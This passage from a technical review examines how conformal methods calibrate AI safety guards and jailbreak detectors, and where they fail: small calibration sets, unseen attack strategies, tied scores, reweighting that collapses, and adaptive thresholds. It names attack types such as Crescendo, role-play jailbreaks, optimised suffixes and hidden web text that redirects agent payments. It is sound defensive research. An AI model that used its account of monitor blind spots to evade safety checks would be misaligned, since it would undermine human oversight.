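*Conf-Guard* also tested smaller calibration sets of 15, 30, 45 and 60 conversations, drawn from the 416 in the high-compliance Gemini dataset. It reports that the guarantee holds with very few malicious conversations, and that the results with 60 are very close to those with all 416.

The main graphs for this claim use a single calibration subset of each size. Their error bands show only the uncertainty from the test conversations, with the calibration subset held fixed. A curve that meets its targets therefore shows only that one particular set of 15 conversations gave good thresholds. Another set of 15 might not have, since the guarantee is an average over calibration sets.

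With 15 conversations, the method also can't support a target below 1/16, or 6.25%. For stricter targets, it halts every conversation at the start, so the strictest part of the 15-conversation curve meets its targets without using the detector. The limit is 3.2% for 30 conversations, 2.2% for 45 and 1.6% for 60.

The Beta distribution from the earlier section on sample size gives the risk for each set size at a 10% target, if the conversations are independent draws.

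| Malicious conversations | Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% | Miss rate not exceeded in 95% of draws |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | lowest peak | 6.3% | 21% | 18.1% |
| 30 | 3rd-lowest | 9.7% | 41% | 19.5% |
| 45 | 4th-lowest | 8.7% | 33% | 16.3% |
| 60 | 6th-lowest | 9.8% | 44% | 16.7% |
| 416 | 41st-lowest | 9.8% | 44% | 12.3% |

The threshold calibrated on 15 conversations is the least likely to have a miss rate above 10%, but only because rounding lowers it to the lowest peak score, which causes more false refusals.

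An appendix to the paper comes closer to testing how much the choice of subset matters. For sizes from 5 to 100, the team drew 200 subsets at each target, recalibrated on every one, and plotted the average result with an interval containing 95% of them. The intervals narrow as the sets grow, as the theory predicts. How many conversations are enough depends on the target, although according to the paper a moderate number is enough because the width of the intervals stabilizes quickly. Going from 60 conversations to 416 lowers the 95% limit from 16.7% to 12.3%, which would matter to an operator who had promised 10%. All 200 subsets also came from the same 416 conversations, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary if different conversations had been collected.

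### Attack strategies left out of calibration

*Conf-Guard* tested the method on shifted data by calibrating on ten of the 13 attack strategies and evaluating on the other three, ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot in the Door. The target held with most detectors but failed with some, including Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that reads only the user's messages. The paper concludes that the method can be quite robust to such shifts.

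This was a fairly mild shift, because the same Gemini model wrote the known and the unseen attacks, on the same ten topics and against the same target model. The trial also tested only one of the 286 ways to leave out three of the 13 strategies. If future strategies are like random draws from the same pool, ten known strategies can support an average miss rate of 1/11 for a new one, by the group argument in the previous section. The trial instead calibrated on all the conversations as if they were separate draws. Its success with most detectors is encouraging, but the guarantee does not explain it.

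If new strategies can break the target, an operator would like to know when one has arrived. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal p-values for this. The system compares each attack prompt with the calibration prompts from every known source and averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm when even the best-matching source has looked implausible for three steps in a row. This detector caught 46% of unseen sources, and an alternative that uses the whole history caught 65%. Adding either one to an existing jailbreak defence made the combined system escalate 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded. The paper's theorem limits false alarms while a known source is active, but it doesn't bound the miss rate of the underlying detector. The system also needs a stream of attack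 prompts, so it would be little help against a single new jailbreak.

Detecting a shift is also easier than correcting for it. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) reweighted the calibration data to correct for shifts, but the weights became useless for three of four safety classifiers.

### Two thousand legitimate emails

The email trial by Bista and colleagues covers a related task and bounds false positives rather than missed detections. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails with a target of 1% false positives, then tested on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 bad ones, most of them spam rather than phishing. The conformal threshold cut Claude Sonnet 4's false positives from 4.0% to 0.8% but made it miss more bad emails.

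A fine-tuned BERT classifier gained much less from a conformal threshold. Its false positive rate was 0.8% with a threshold tuned on separate validation emails and 0.6% with the conformal one, while the share of bad emails caught fell from 99.6% to 99.5%. If 2% of emails were bad, the conformal threshold would still raise about 25 fewer false alarms per 10,000 emails. With a good detector and 2,000 calibration emails, an ordinary threshold may do nearly as well as a conformal one, although it comes with no guarantee.

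Bista and colleagues also recalibrated the BERT classifier on smaller sets.

| Legitimate emails | False-positive rate, mean and standard deviation | Bad emails caught, mean and standard deviation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 98.8% ± 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.6% ± 0.3 | 99.4% ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 99.5% ± 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.6% ± 0.0 | 99.5% ± 0.0 |

The average false positive rate stays below the target at every calibration size. With 100 emails, however, the standard deviation is as large as the average, and Bista and colleagues warn that individual draws can exceed the target. In theory, about 37% of draws should exceed it, and one in 20 should give more than about 3% false positives. They recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 legitimate emails and having people review everything when a system first starts.

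The last row shows no variation because a subset of all 2,000 emails is always the same set. Different samples of 2,000 emails from the same source would give different thresholds, and the true false-positive rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The average stays at 0.6% for a similar reason. For a target of 1%, theory predicts an average close to 1.0% at each of these sizes, but every subset came from the same pool and was tested on the same emails, so any chance skew in the pool affected all four rows.

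The researchers also tested the detectors on shifted data by calibrating on legitimate emails from one collection and testing on another. With a 1% target, BERT's false-positive rate was 2.1% when it was calibrated on Enron emails and tested on SpamAssassin emails, compared with 1.1% when SpamAssassin emails were used for both. When calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, GPT-4o flagged 1.7% of legitimate emails, up from 0.1% when Enron emails were used for both. Claude stayed below 1% in both directions. In the worse direction for each, an operator using BERT or GPT-4o would get roughly twice as many false alarms as intended.

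### Coarse and tied scores

GPT-4o's jump from 0.1% to 1.7% probably has to do with its having only ten distinct scores. On the main test set, moving its threshold by one step changes the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1.5%. A 1% target therefore requires the 0.1% setting, which catches 56.4% of bad emails, while the next setting would catch 88.7%. A small change in the calibration emails can move the threshold a whole step and raise the error rate from far below the target to well above it.

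The steps also mean that changing the target false-positive rate may not change the threshold. For GPT-4o, Bista and colleagues got the same threshold at every target they tried from 0.1% to 1%. Claude's threshold was the same at 1% and 5%, so raising the target from one to the other would have caught no more bad emails. At a 10% target, Claude's false-positive rate rose to 6.0% and it caught 97.0% of bad emails. BERT, which produced 1,176 distinct scores, followed its target much more closely, with false-positive rates of 5.2% at a 5% target and 9.7% at 10%.

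More distinct scores don't always help. When GPT-4o answered once with some randomness, it produced 33 distinct scores instead of ten, but the conformal threshold caught only 28.5% of bad emails. A single random answer also adds noise, and a few legitimate emails with unusually high scores can raise a 1% threshold. The improvement described earlier, to 73.2%, came from averaging three answers.

Ties cause the same trouble for a miss-rate target. Suppose six of the team's 40 harmful prompts share the lowest score, 0.1. The 4th-lowest score is then also 0.1, so the system has to flag everything that scores 0.1 or more. It misses none of the 40, but it may flag most benign prompts too. Raising the threshold to the next score would miss all six, an observed rate of 15%, and break the rule. A larger calibration set or a better choice of rank can't produce a threshold between the two.

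In the extreme case, a guard gives only a verdict, so there is no threshold to lower when it misses attacks. GPT-4.1 gave only verdicts in the *Conf-Guard* trial. On the high-compliance Gemini data, it halted no benign conversations but let 72.6% of attacks succeed. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* that such limited output is common, because many deployed guards return only a flag or a rough severity level and many hosted models don't reveal their internal probabilities.

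An alternative is to vary the instructions given to the guard, a language model that answers "block" or "allow". In the simpler of two methods, a program writes several candidate instructions. The method tests each candidate on held-out harmful prompts and computes a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its miss rate. Because there are several candidates, it divides the permitted chance of error equally among them. It discards any candidate whose limit is above the target and, from the rest, picks the one that lets through the most benign prompts. On four datasets of attacks such as prompt injection and data leaks, the chosen instructions kept the miss rate within the target on held-out tests.

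This method needs more data than a conformal threshold with an average guarantee, but its guarantee holds with high confidence for the guard in use. With 40 harmful prompts, a 10% target miss rate and 95% confidence, the team could test at most three candidates, and a candidate would pass only if it missed none of the 40. Testing ten candidates would require at least 51 harmful prompts. If no candidate passes, the method returns nothing, which is more useful to an operator than a threshold that flags everything.

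### Rare categories and the wrong error

An average can also hide failures in a rare category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows this for AI agents that send emails or make payments. An attacker may hide text on a web page to try to change the recipient, account or password that an agent uses. The researchers set a separate conformal threshold for each type of field, and count an error when the system allows a field that an attacker has changed.

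Each model had between 145 and 531 calibration fields for recipients, accounts and other targets of an action, enough for a 1% limit. The observed error rate was between 0.0% and 0.3% across six models. Staying within the limit greatly reduced usefulness, which was between 9.4% and 14.9% on the study's measure. Several methods with a single threshold scored above 20% but exceeded the error limit. The detector score in this comparison was also computed with access to the attacker's own text, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

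Credentials were much rarer, with at most 22 calibration fields and sometimes none. The smallest error rate that such sets can support averaged 6.7% for the model with the most credential fields and 63.6% for the model with the fewest. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with other high-risk fields. This restores a usable threshold, but the guarantee then applies to the whole pool, and the error rate for credentials alone could be much higher. They also note that fields from the same episode may be correlated, so the effective sample size may be smaller than the number of fields.

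Some conformal guarantees for AI safety don't cover a detector's errors. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2025) describes a system that checks a chatbot's answer as it is being written and goes back to rewrite any claim that a guard model considers unsafe. Kang and colleagues bound the risk of the finished answers, and in their tests the observed risk stayed below the 10% limit. But they define risk as the guard model's own estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe, so a harmful answer that the guard scores at 0.02 counts as nearly harmless. The experiment therefore tests whether the system keeps the guard's scores low, not how often the guard is wrong. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends heavily on the guard's quality.

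### Checking one threshold

A team that calibrates its threshold on 40 harmful prompts cannot learn that threshold's miss rate from these trials. Averages over many calibration sets match the theory, but by the same theory about 42% of such thresholds should miss more than 10% of harmful prompts. A trial could check that figure with many separate calibration sets and a large test set. The 416 conversations in the largest *Conf-Guard* datasets would make ten separate sets of 40, and about four of the ten thresholds should miss more than 10%. It would be hard to identify those four with only 208 test conversations.

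To confirm with 95% confidence that its threshold misses at most 10% of harmful prompts, a team needs at least 29 fresh harmful prompts, and with only 29 the detector must catch every one. Even a threshold with a true miss rate of 5% would pass that test less than a quarter of the time. If the team can find 29 more prompts from the same source, it would usually do better to add them to the original 40 and recalibrate. With 69 prompts, it could set the threshold at the third-lowest score and keep the 95% guarantee, whereas with 40 it had to use the lowest.

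## Can reweighting the calibration prompts restore the error rate?

A team whose traffic has changed may not be able to find 40 new harmful prompts, so it will want to keep using the 40 it has. If role-play jailbreaks have become more common, for instance, it can give its role-play examples more weight. The fixed weights described earlier work similarly but leave a coverage gap. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed that one particular choice of weights eliminates the gap.

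### The weighted rule

That weight is the likelihood ratio,

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is how common prompt x is among harmful prompts in the calibration source and q(x) is how common it is among harmful prompts in the new source. A prompt with a weight of 6 is six times as common as it used to be.

The original rank argument relied on each of the 41 harmful prompts being equally likely to be the new one. With two sources this is no longer true, but the chances are still easy to work out. Suppose somebody shuffles the 40 old prompts together with the new one. If prompt i is the new one, it came from the new source and the other 40 came from the old source. The probability of this is proportional to q(xᵢ) times the p values of the other 40, which equals w(xᵢ) times the p values of all 41. That last product is the same whichever prompt is new, so it cancels:

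P(prompt i is the new one) = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x₄₁)).

The system therefore adds up weights where it used to count prompts. For a new prompt with score s, the weighted p-value is

(w(new) + weight of calibration prompts scoring at or below s) / (w(new) + weight of all 40).

The system lets the prompt through if this value is at most 0.10 and flags it otherwise. If every weight is 1, this procedure is the ordinary conformal rule.

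The bound holds because, of the 41 shuffled prompts, those that the system would let through as the new prompt hold at most 10% of the total weight between them. The highest-scoring of these would pass even though all the others score at or below it, and a prompt passes only if the prompts scoring at or below it, including itself, hold at most 10% of the weight. Each prompt's share of the weight is its chance of being the new one, so the system lets the new prompt through with probability at most 10%.

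The w(new) in the numerator serves the same purpose as the earlier 1. Tibshirani and colleagues describe it as reserving some weight for the new prompt and treating its score as the worst possible. Because this weight depends on the prompt, the threshold does too, so two prompts with the same score can get different verdicts.

The guarantee has three conditions. First, the team must know the ratio, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels. Second, any harmful prompt that can appear in the new source must also have been possible in the old one. Prompts in a brand-new cipher break this condition, and reweighting the old prompts can't account for them. Third, the relation between a prompt and its correct label must stay the same. An operator that widened its definition of harmful content would break this condition. Statisticians call a change that meets the third condition covariate shift.

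Reweighting also requires the detector to score prompts the same way it did during calibration. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a case where adding a transcript of peers' replies changes a model's answers to the same questions. Each question is as common as before, so every weight is 1 and reweighting does nothing. The same would happen if a vendor updated a guard model without notice.

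*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the weighting method, in principle, to any joint distribution with a density, including ones where each new case depends on the earlier ones. But the team would have to know that distribution, and the general calculation covers every possible order of the data, which for 41 prompts means about 3 × 10⁴⁹ orders. Prinster and colleagues concentrate on cases where an AI system chooses the next data point, so that the shift is known.

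Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weighted rule on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. In each of 5,000 trials, they used about 375 calibration points and created a shift with a known ratio, so the weighted method's conditions held. With a 90% target, the ordinary method covered 82.2% of the shifted cases and the weighted method covered 90.8%.

### What 40 prompts are worth after weighting

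Suppose role-play jailbreaks rise from about 14% of harmful prompts in the calibration source to about 83% in the new one, and nothing else about harmful prompts changes. Each role-play prompt then has a weight of about 6, and every other harmful prompt about 0.2. Five of the team's 40 harmful prompts are role-play prompts.

The effective sample size summarises how much information is left:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

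If a few prompts have equal weights and the rest have none, the formula for effective sample size counts those few. In this example, five prompts have a weight of 6 and 35 have a weight of 0.2. The weights add up to 37 and their squares add up to 181.4, so the effective sample size is 37²/181.4, or about 7.5. This is below the minimum of nine prompts that the ordinary rule needs for a 10% target.

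The shortage causes a problem as soon as a new role-play prompt arrives. The prompt's weight is 6 out of a total of 43, or 14%. This is over 10%, so the system has to flag the prompt whatever its score. It has to flag benign role-play too, because it must assign the weight before anyone knows whether the prompt is harmful. An operator whose users write a lot of interactive fiction would find this unacceptable. The team would need eight role-play prompts among its 40 before the rule could let any role-play through.

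For all other prompts the rule becomes very lax. A new prompt with a weight of 0.2 goes through if no role-play calibration prompt scores at or below it and at most 17 of the other 35 do. The system could miss up to half of these prompts. They make up only 17% of new harmful prompts, so missing half of them adds less than 9 percentage points to the overall miss rate, which stays within the target. But few teams would choose to have their misses distributed this way.

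Leaving the calibration prompts unweighted is also risky. The average miss rate in the old source is then 9.8%, and in the worst case all the missed prompts are role-play. Role-play prompts are six times as common in the new source, so the miss rate there could reach about 59%. A team that knew only that no weight exceeded 6 could apply the ordinary rule with a sixth of its 10% target, about 1.7%. That would guarantee an average miss rate of at most 10% in the new source, but it requires at least 59 harmful prompts for calibration.

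Reweighting can handle a milder shift. Suppose half of the 40 calibration prompts are role-play, compared with three-quarters of the prompts in the new source. The role-play prompts then get a weight of 1.5 and the others 0.5, which gives an effective sample size of 32. A new role-play prompt has only 3.6% of the total weight, so the detector's decision still depends on its score.

Even with the right weights, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, as *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes. In the aircraft-wing trials, coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights than without them. Tibshirani and colleagues found almost the same spread when they ran the ordinary method with only as many calibration points as the effective sample size. The effective sample size was a good guide to the spread in those trials, but it is only a rule of thumb. Elvira,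 Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that its derivation rests on many assumptions and approximations. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) warns that a high value does not imply that the weights are good, although a low value does indicate a problem.

### The ratio among harmful prompts

In the example, the team knew how common role-play had become among harmful prompts. In practice, a team is more likely to have a large, unlabeled log of recent traffic. It could weight each calibration prompt by how common that type of prompt is in the log relative to the calibration set, counting harmful and benign prompts together.

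Weighting harmful prompts by how common each text is in one source relative to the other, measured among all prompts, would be valid under covariate shift. If the probability that a prompt is harmful, given its content, is the same in both sources, then this ratio among harmful prompts equals the ratio among all prompts times a constant, and the constant cancels. But nobody can estimate how common each individual text is. The team has to use features instead, such as whether a prompt involves role-play. Most prompts with a given feature are benign, so the ratio for that feature mainly reflects benign prompts.

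Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and 10% of benign traffic is now role-play, up from 5%. Role-play makes up 10.07% of all traffic if 83% of harmful prompts are role-play, and 9.99% if none are. The team could not tell these cases apart, because an equally small change in benign role-play would hide the difference. In both cases, weights based on the log would count role-play prompts about twice as much as other prompts, but the correct factor is 30 in the first case and zero in the second.

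The assumption behind the shortcut also fails here, because the proportion of role-play prompts that are harmful differs between the two sources. This is partly because the team built its calibration set by hand, with one harmful prompt for every ten benign ones. The 400 benign prompts don't have this problem, because nearly all unlabelled traffic is benign and the log therefore gives a good estimate of the ratio among benign prompts. Reweighting them can help keep the false-positive rate on target, although recalibrating on recent benign traffic is usually simpler.

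### Estimating the weights

The usual way to estimate a likelihood ratio is to train a classifier to tell the two sources apart. If the classifier gives a prompt probability r of coming from the new source, the estimated weight is r/(1 − r), up to a constant. For the miss rate, both training samples should contain only harmful prompts.

In the aircraft-wing trials, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage, as good as the true weights. But this was an easy case because it had only five measured variables and several hundred points, and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression, one of the two classifiers, assumes. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports that, under suitable conditions, estimated weights can even give a less variable result than the true weights in large samples.

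When the estimates are wrong, a theorem in *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) limits the damage. If the weights are scaled to average 1 in the calibration source, and the team estimated them from separate data, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ × (average of |estimated weight − true weight|).

The last term is the total variation distance between the team's estimate of the new source and the actual new source. If the team thinks role-play makes up 60% of new harmful prompts but the true figure is 83%, the miss rate can exceed its target by up to 23 percentage points. Weighting therefore helps only if the team's estimate is closer to the actual new source than the old source was.

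The limit is conservative for simple groups like these. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives far tighter limits for weights that depend only on which group a case belongs to. If a team knows that the mix of a few familiar attack types has shifted and decides to reweight, it should use weights of this kind. But it still needs to estimate each type's share among new harmful prompts, which normally requires finding and labelling some. If it labels 20, it could calibrate on those directly instead of reweighting.

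Finer weights can come from a classifier that reads embeddings, but when the two samples don't overlap, the classifier can separate them perfectly and the estimated ratios become extreme. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves far apart on a line. The true ratio changes at a finite rate along the line, but the best-fitting logistic classifier is infinitely steep. More data helps little. In a similar toy problem, *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

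With 768-coordinate embeddings, a common size, a linear classifier can nearly always separate 40 prompts from another 40 perfectly, even if the prompts were assigned to the two groups at random and there is no real difference between them.

Many implementations cap extreme weights. In the role-play example, lowering the role-play weight from 6 to 1.5 reduces a new role-play prompt's share to 9.4%, so the system can let it through if it scores below all 40 calibration prompts. But the capped weights correspond to a source where only 55% of harmful prompts are role-play, so by the limit above, the miss rate can be as high as 38%. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) builds the cap into the estimation instead of applying it afterwards, and compensates with a slightly stricter target. This restores a guarantee, including one for the calibration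 set in use, but a stricter target is hard to meet with 40 prompts.

### Four safety classifiers

Leong tried reweighting on four safety classifiers, with 300 calibration prompts and a 90% coverage target. The classifiers were a fine-tuned DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, with 86 million parameters each, Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, and ShieldGemma, with 9 billion. For each safety classifier, Leong estimated the weights using a logistic classifier that distinguished embeddings of the calibration prompts from embeddings of new prompts.

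The new prompts were public jailbreaks, paraphrases of harmful prompts, or harmful prompts with a suffix optimised to fool DeBERTa. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage each classifier lost, and how many it regained after reweighting.

| Classifier | Public jailbreaks, lost / regained | Paraphrases, lost / regained | Optimised suffixes, lost / regained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 8.5 / 16.0 | 51.5 / 39.0 | 32.5 / 2.0 |
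| Text-Moderation | 9.0 / 2.0 | 51.5 / 0.5 | −2.0 / 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.0 / 2.0 | 71.5 / 1.5 | 26.0 / 10.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 22.5 / 7.5 | 72.5 / 0.5 | 44.5 / 6.0 |

Only DeBERTa benefited much from reweighting. For the other three, the logistic classifier separated the old and new prompts perfectly and gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of coming from the new source, so every weight should have been close to zero. Leong had limited weights to between 0.1 and 10, so all 300 ended up at 0.1.

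Equal weights treat every calibration prompt the same, so the method gave roughly the ordinary threshold. The effective sample size was still 300, the highest possible value, because the weights add up to 30 and their squares to 3, and 30²/3 is 300. The formula measures only how uneven the weights are, and these were completely even because the estimate had failed. For DeBERTa on paraphrases, where reweighting helped most, the effective sample size was 46.

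Leong's limits on the weights helped hide the failure. Under the exact rule, a new prompt would have had a much larger weight than the calibration prompts, and the system would have had to treat its score as the worst possible, which is safe but useless. Leong instead fixed the new prompt's weight at 1. With the other weights at 0.1, this raised the effective quantile from 90.3% to 93.0%, which explains at least part of the small gains in the table.

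Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights fixed the collapse on public jailbreaks. Leong used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, while their effective sample sizes fell from 300 to 19.6 and 85, respectively. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both detectors' weights collapsed with 128. Leong did not measure whether coverage recovers on the other two kinds of shift.

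A team with 40 prompts could not count on the same recovery. If reweighting reduced the effective sample size by the same proportion, Llama Guard's 19.6 out of 300 would become 2.6 out of 40, far below the nine required for a 10% target. ShieldGemma's 85 would become about 11, which is barely enough.

Some of the collapse comes from having too many dimensions for the number of prompts. Leong split ordinary prompts at random into a pretend old source of 300 and a pretend new source of 200, so there was no real difference between the sources to find. Using Text-Moderation's embeddings, the logistic classifier memorised its training prompts, with 94% accuracy on them but an AUC of only 0.53 on held-out prompts, and 30% of the weights still fell to the lower limit. DeBERTa's embeddings have the same number of dimensions but did not collapse in this test, so dimension isn't the whole explanation.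 Leong didn't run the test on the two larger models.

A held-out test of this kind is a better check than the effective sample size. If the classifier can't separate held-out prompts, the extreme weights are noise. If it separates them almost perfectly, the sources hardly overlap in that embedding, and the old prompts are of little use for calibration. Teams should also check how many weights are at a limit.

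The coverage figures are hard to interpret because all 300 calibration prompts were benign and all the new prompts were labelled harmful. In effect, the method found the distance from 0 within which about 90% of benign prompts scored, and counted a harmful prompt as covered if it scored within the same distance of 1. The rank argument doesn't imply that 90% of harmful prompts will be covered, even when nothing has shifted. So the losses in the table combine a change in wording with a change from benign to harmful prompts, as Leong acknowledges. Roughly 14% to 20% of the examples in the paraphrase data were also refusals from the model asked to write the paraphrases, which probably made the losses look worse.

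The gains are also uncertain because a prompt counts as covered if the system returns both labels, and Leong did not measure how often that happened. DeBERTa's coverage on public jailbreaks rose to 98.5%, above its starting level, perhaps because the system was returning both labels for many prompts. The experiment is good evidence that estimated weights can fail without warning, but it doesn't show that reweighting can restore a miss rate, because the calibration used no harmful prompts.

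### One threshold for a whole batch

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of new prompts that take up too much of the weight. It also estimates ratios from embeddings, but replaces the new prompt's own weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. The same threshold then applies to every prompt in a batch, and a single unusual prompt cannot make the system abstain.

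Lin and colleagues tested 16 language models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. For each model, they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, in all 272 ordered pairs. The answer sets were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Without reweighting, every model fell well short on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. Reweighting raised the median coverage of every model, and the answer sets grew only modestly. Most of the improvement came on pairs where coverage had been poor, so reweighting was not simply enlarging every set.

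This result is more encouraging than Leong's, but the problem is also easier. The target was average coverage over all questions, which requires the ratio among all questions, and that can be estimated from unlabelled questions alone. A miss rate requires the ratio among harmful prompts.

The method also doesn't solve the shortage of data. Lin and colleagues prove that the share of weight reserved for the new prompt lies between 1/(m + 1) and 1/(√m + 1), where m is the effective sample size. In the role-play example, these limits are 12% and 27%, and the share is 14%. This is above a 10% target, so the system flags every prompt at that target, including those with a weight of 0.2 that the original rule could let through. A 10% target requires an effective sample size of at least 9, and the share is guaranteed to be small enough only when the effective sample size is at least 81.

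Their guarantee also includes a coverage gap like the one discussed earlier, which depends on how differently the detector scores old and new prompts. With their default setting, the method does not become more cautious when all the calibration weights are low, although they suggest that it does because low weights indicate a large shift. If all the weights are equally low, the largest weight is low too, and the method reduces to the ordinary conformal rule. It would therefore miss the kind of collapse that Leong found.

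### What unlabelled traffic cannot settle

Some of these problems would remain even with better estimation. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, a team can work out its accuracy on a new source from unlabelled data only if the old data and the assumptions about the shift already determine how the new cases should be labelled. For numerical predictions, *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that even under covariate shift, no useful method has a finite-sample guarantee unless the team knows either the shift or the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) gives a similar result, which doesn't apply when the shift is known.

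Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a version that applies directly to separate error rates for each label. Their proof uses two possible worlds that produce the same unlabelled data.

Suppose that out of 100,000 new prompts, 100 are recognisable attacks with high detector scores and 1,000 are written in an odd new style that gets low scores. The odd prompts could all be harmless or all be a new kind of jailbreak, and the traffic log and old calibration prompts would be identical in both cases. If they are harmless, the team can keep a high threshold. If they are jailbreaks, there are 1,100 harmful prompts, and a 10% miss rate allows at most 110 misses, so the system has to flag at least 890 of the odd ones. A method without labels for the new prompts must treat them the same way in both cases.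 If it meets the 10% limit when the odd prompts are jailbreaks, it raises at least 890 false alarms when they are harmless, which nearly uses up the team's 1% allowance for false positives.

A longer log would only measure the share of odd prompts more precisely, and partly random decisions don't help either. Han and colleagues say that this result applies to unrestricted shifts. If only the proportion of harmful prompts has changed, the old thresholds still work. Weighting also works under covariate shift with overlap, because the old labelled data would include some of the odd prompts and show whether they are harmful. The result is therefore most serious for new kinds of attack, which the old data do not contain.

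Their experiments on recognising images and human actions show how hard it is to guess which situation applies. They set a separate threshold for each class using only old data, aiming for 90% coverage. On deliberately corrupted images, this raised coverage of the worst class to 66.9%, from 38.7% with a shared threshold. When they moved from one set of motion-sensor recordings to another, the worst class had almost no coverage with either method. No one could have predicted this difference from the old thresholds alone.

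### Auditing the new source

Labels from the new source resolve the ambiguity. Han and colleagues propose an audit that collects labelled examples of each class from that source and sets each threshold with the binomial sum from the earlier section on sample size. If a class has too few examples, the audit returns an infinite threshold in their notation, which for harmful prompts means flagging every prompt.

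The audit divides the allowed chance of failure between the classes and reserves half of it for keeping the thresholds from being too cautious. With two classes, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, it needs at least 42 prompts from each class. A team that cares only about the miss rate can use the whole allowance for it and needs only 29, as before. In their new results, Han and colleagues show that halving the error in a threshold takes about four times as many labelled examples, and that no method can avoid this by making better use of unlabelled data when the shift is unrestricted.

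Han and colleagues also give a formula for how many randomly chosen prompts a team should label to be confident of getting enough of each class. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the formula gives about 98,000 prompts for a usable threshold on both labels.

A smaller audit can do worse than the old data. In one experiment with 60 types of human action, Han and colleagues compared thresholds from the old source with ordinary conformal thresholds from a few new labels. With 19 new examples per class, average coverage of the worst tenth of classes was 75.7%, compared with 79.3% using the old source. The new labels gave higher coverage only at about 42 per class. The shift was fairly mild, since the people in the recordings changed but the actions did not. A team that suspects a similarly mild shift could reasonably keep its 40 old prompts until it has about as many new ones. If a new kind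 of attack has appeared, the old prompts contain no information about it, and even nine new examples would support a 10% average miss rate on attacks of that kind.

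## Can the threshold be corrected after deployment?

Reweighting requires estimating in advance how new prompts differ from old ones. An operator can instead deploy the original threshold, watch for mistakes and adjust it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a rule for making these adjustments, with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of prompts.

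### A small step after each error

Adaptive conformal inference keeps the usual rank rule but replaces the fixed target miss rate with a working target that moves. Each time the operator learns whether the system caught a harmful prompt, it updates the working target:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the real target, αₜ is the working target when the t-th harmful prompt arrives, and γ is the step size. The error errₜ is 1 if the system missed that prompt and 0 if it caught it. Benign prompts trigger no update because the miss rate is measured only on harmful ones.

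With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working target by 0.009 and a catch raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one harmful prompt in ten gets through. In the running example, the first miss takes the working target from 0.100 to 0.091. Multiplying by 41 gives 3.7, so the threshold drops from the 4th-lowest to the 3rd-lowest of the 40 harmful scores, and it takes seven catches to move back.

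The guarantee follows from what happens at the extremes. If the working target falls below zero, the system flags everything, cannot miss, and the working target rises again. If it goes above 1, the system flags nothing, misses every harmful prompt, and the working target falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Over T labelled harmful prompts it moves by γ × (αT − number of misses), and since it can't have moved far, the number of misses must be close to αT. The observed miss rate differs from α by at most

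(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a starting level of 0.10 and 1,000 labelled harmful prompts, a step size of 0.01 gives 0.91/10, or about 9 percentage points, and a step size of 0.05 gives 0.95/50, or about 2 points.

These figures overstate the safety risk, because most of the deviation they allow is toward missing fewer harmful prompts than the target. The working target can fall by only about 0.10 before the system flags everything, but it can rise by 0.90. By the same argument, the number of misses is at most αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is 111 out of 1,000 with the smaller step and 103 with the larger one.

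This limit applies to the thresholds the team uses, without averaging over calibration sets. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it covers only the average error rate over the whole stream.

### The price of larger steps

| Step size | Limit on deviation after 1,000 harmful prompts | Most misses possible in 1,000 | Misses in a row, starting from a 10% working target, before the system flags everything |
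|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.005 | 18.1 points | 121 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 points | 111 | 9 |
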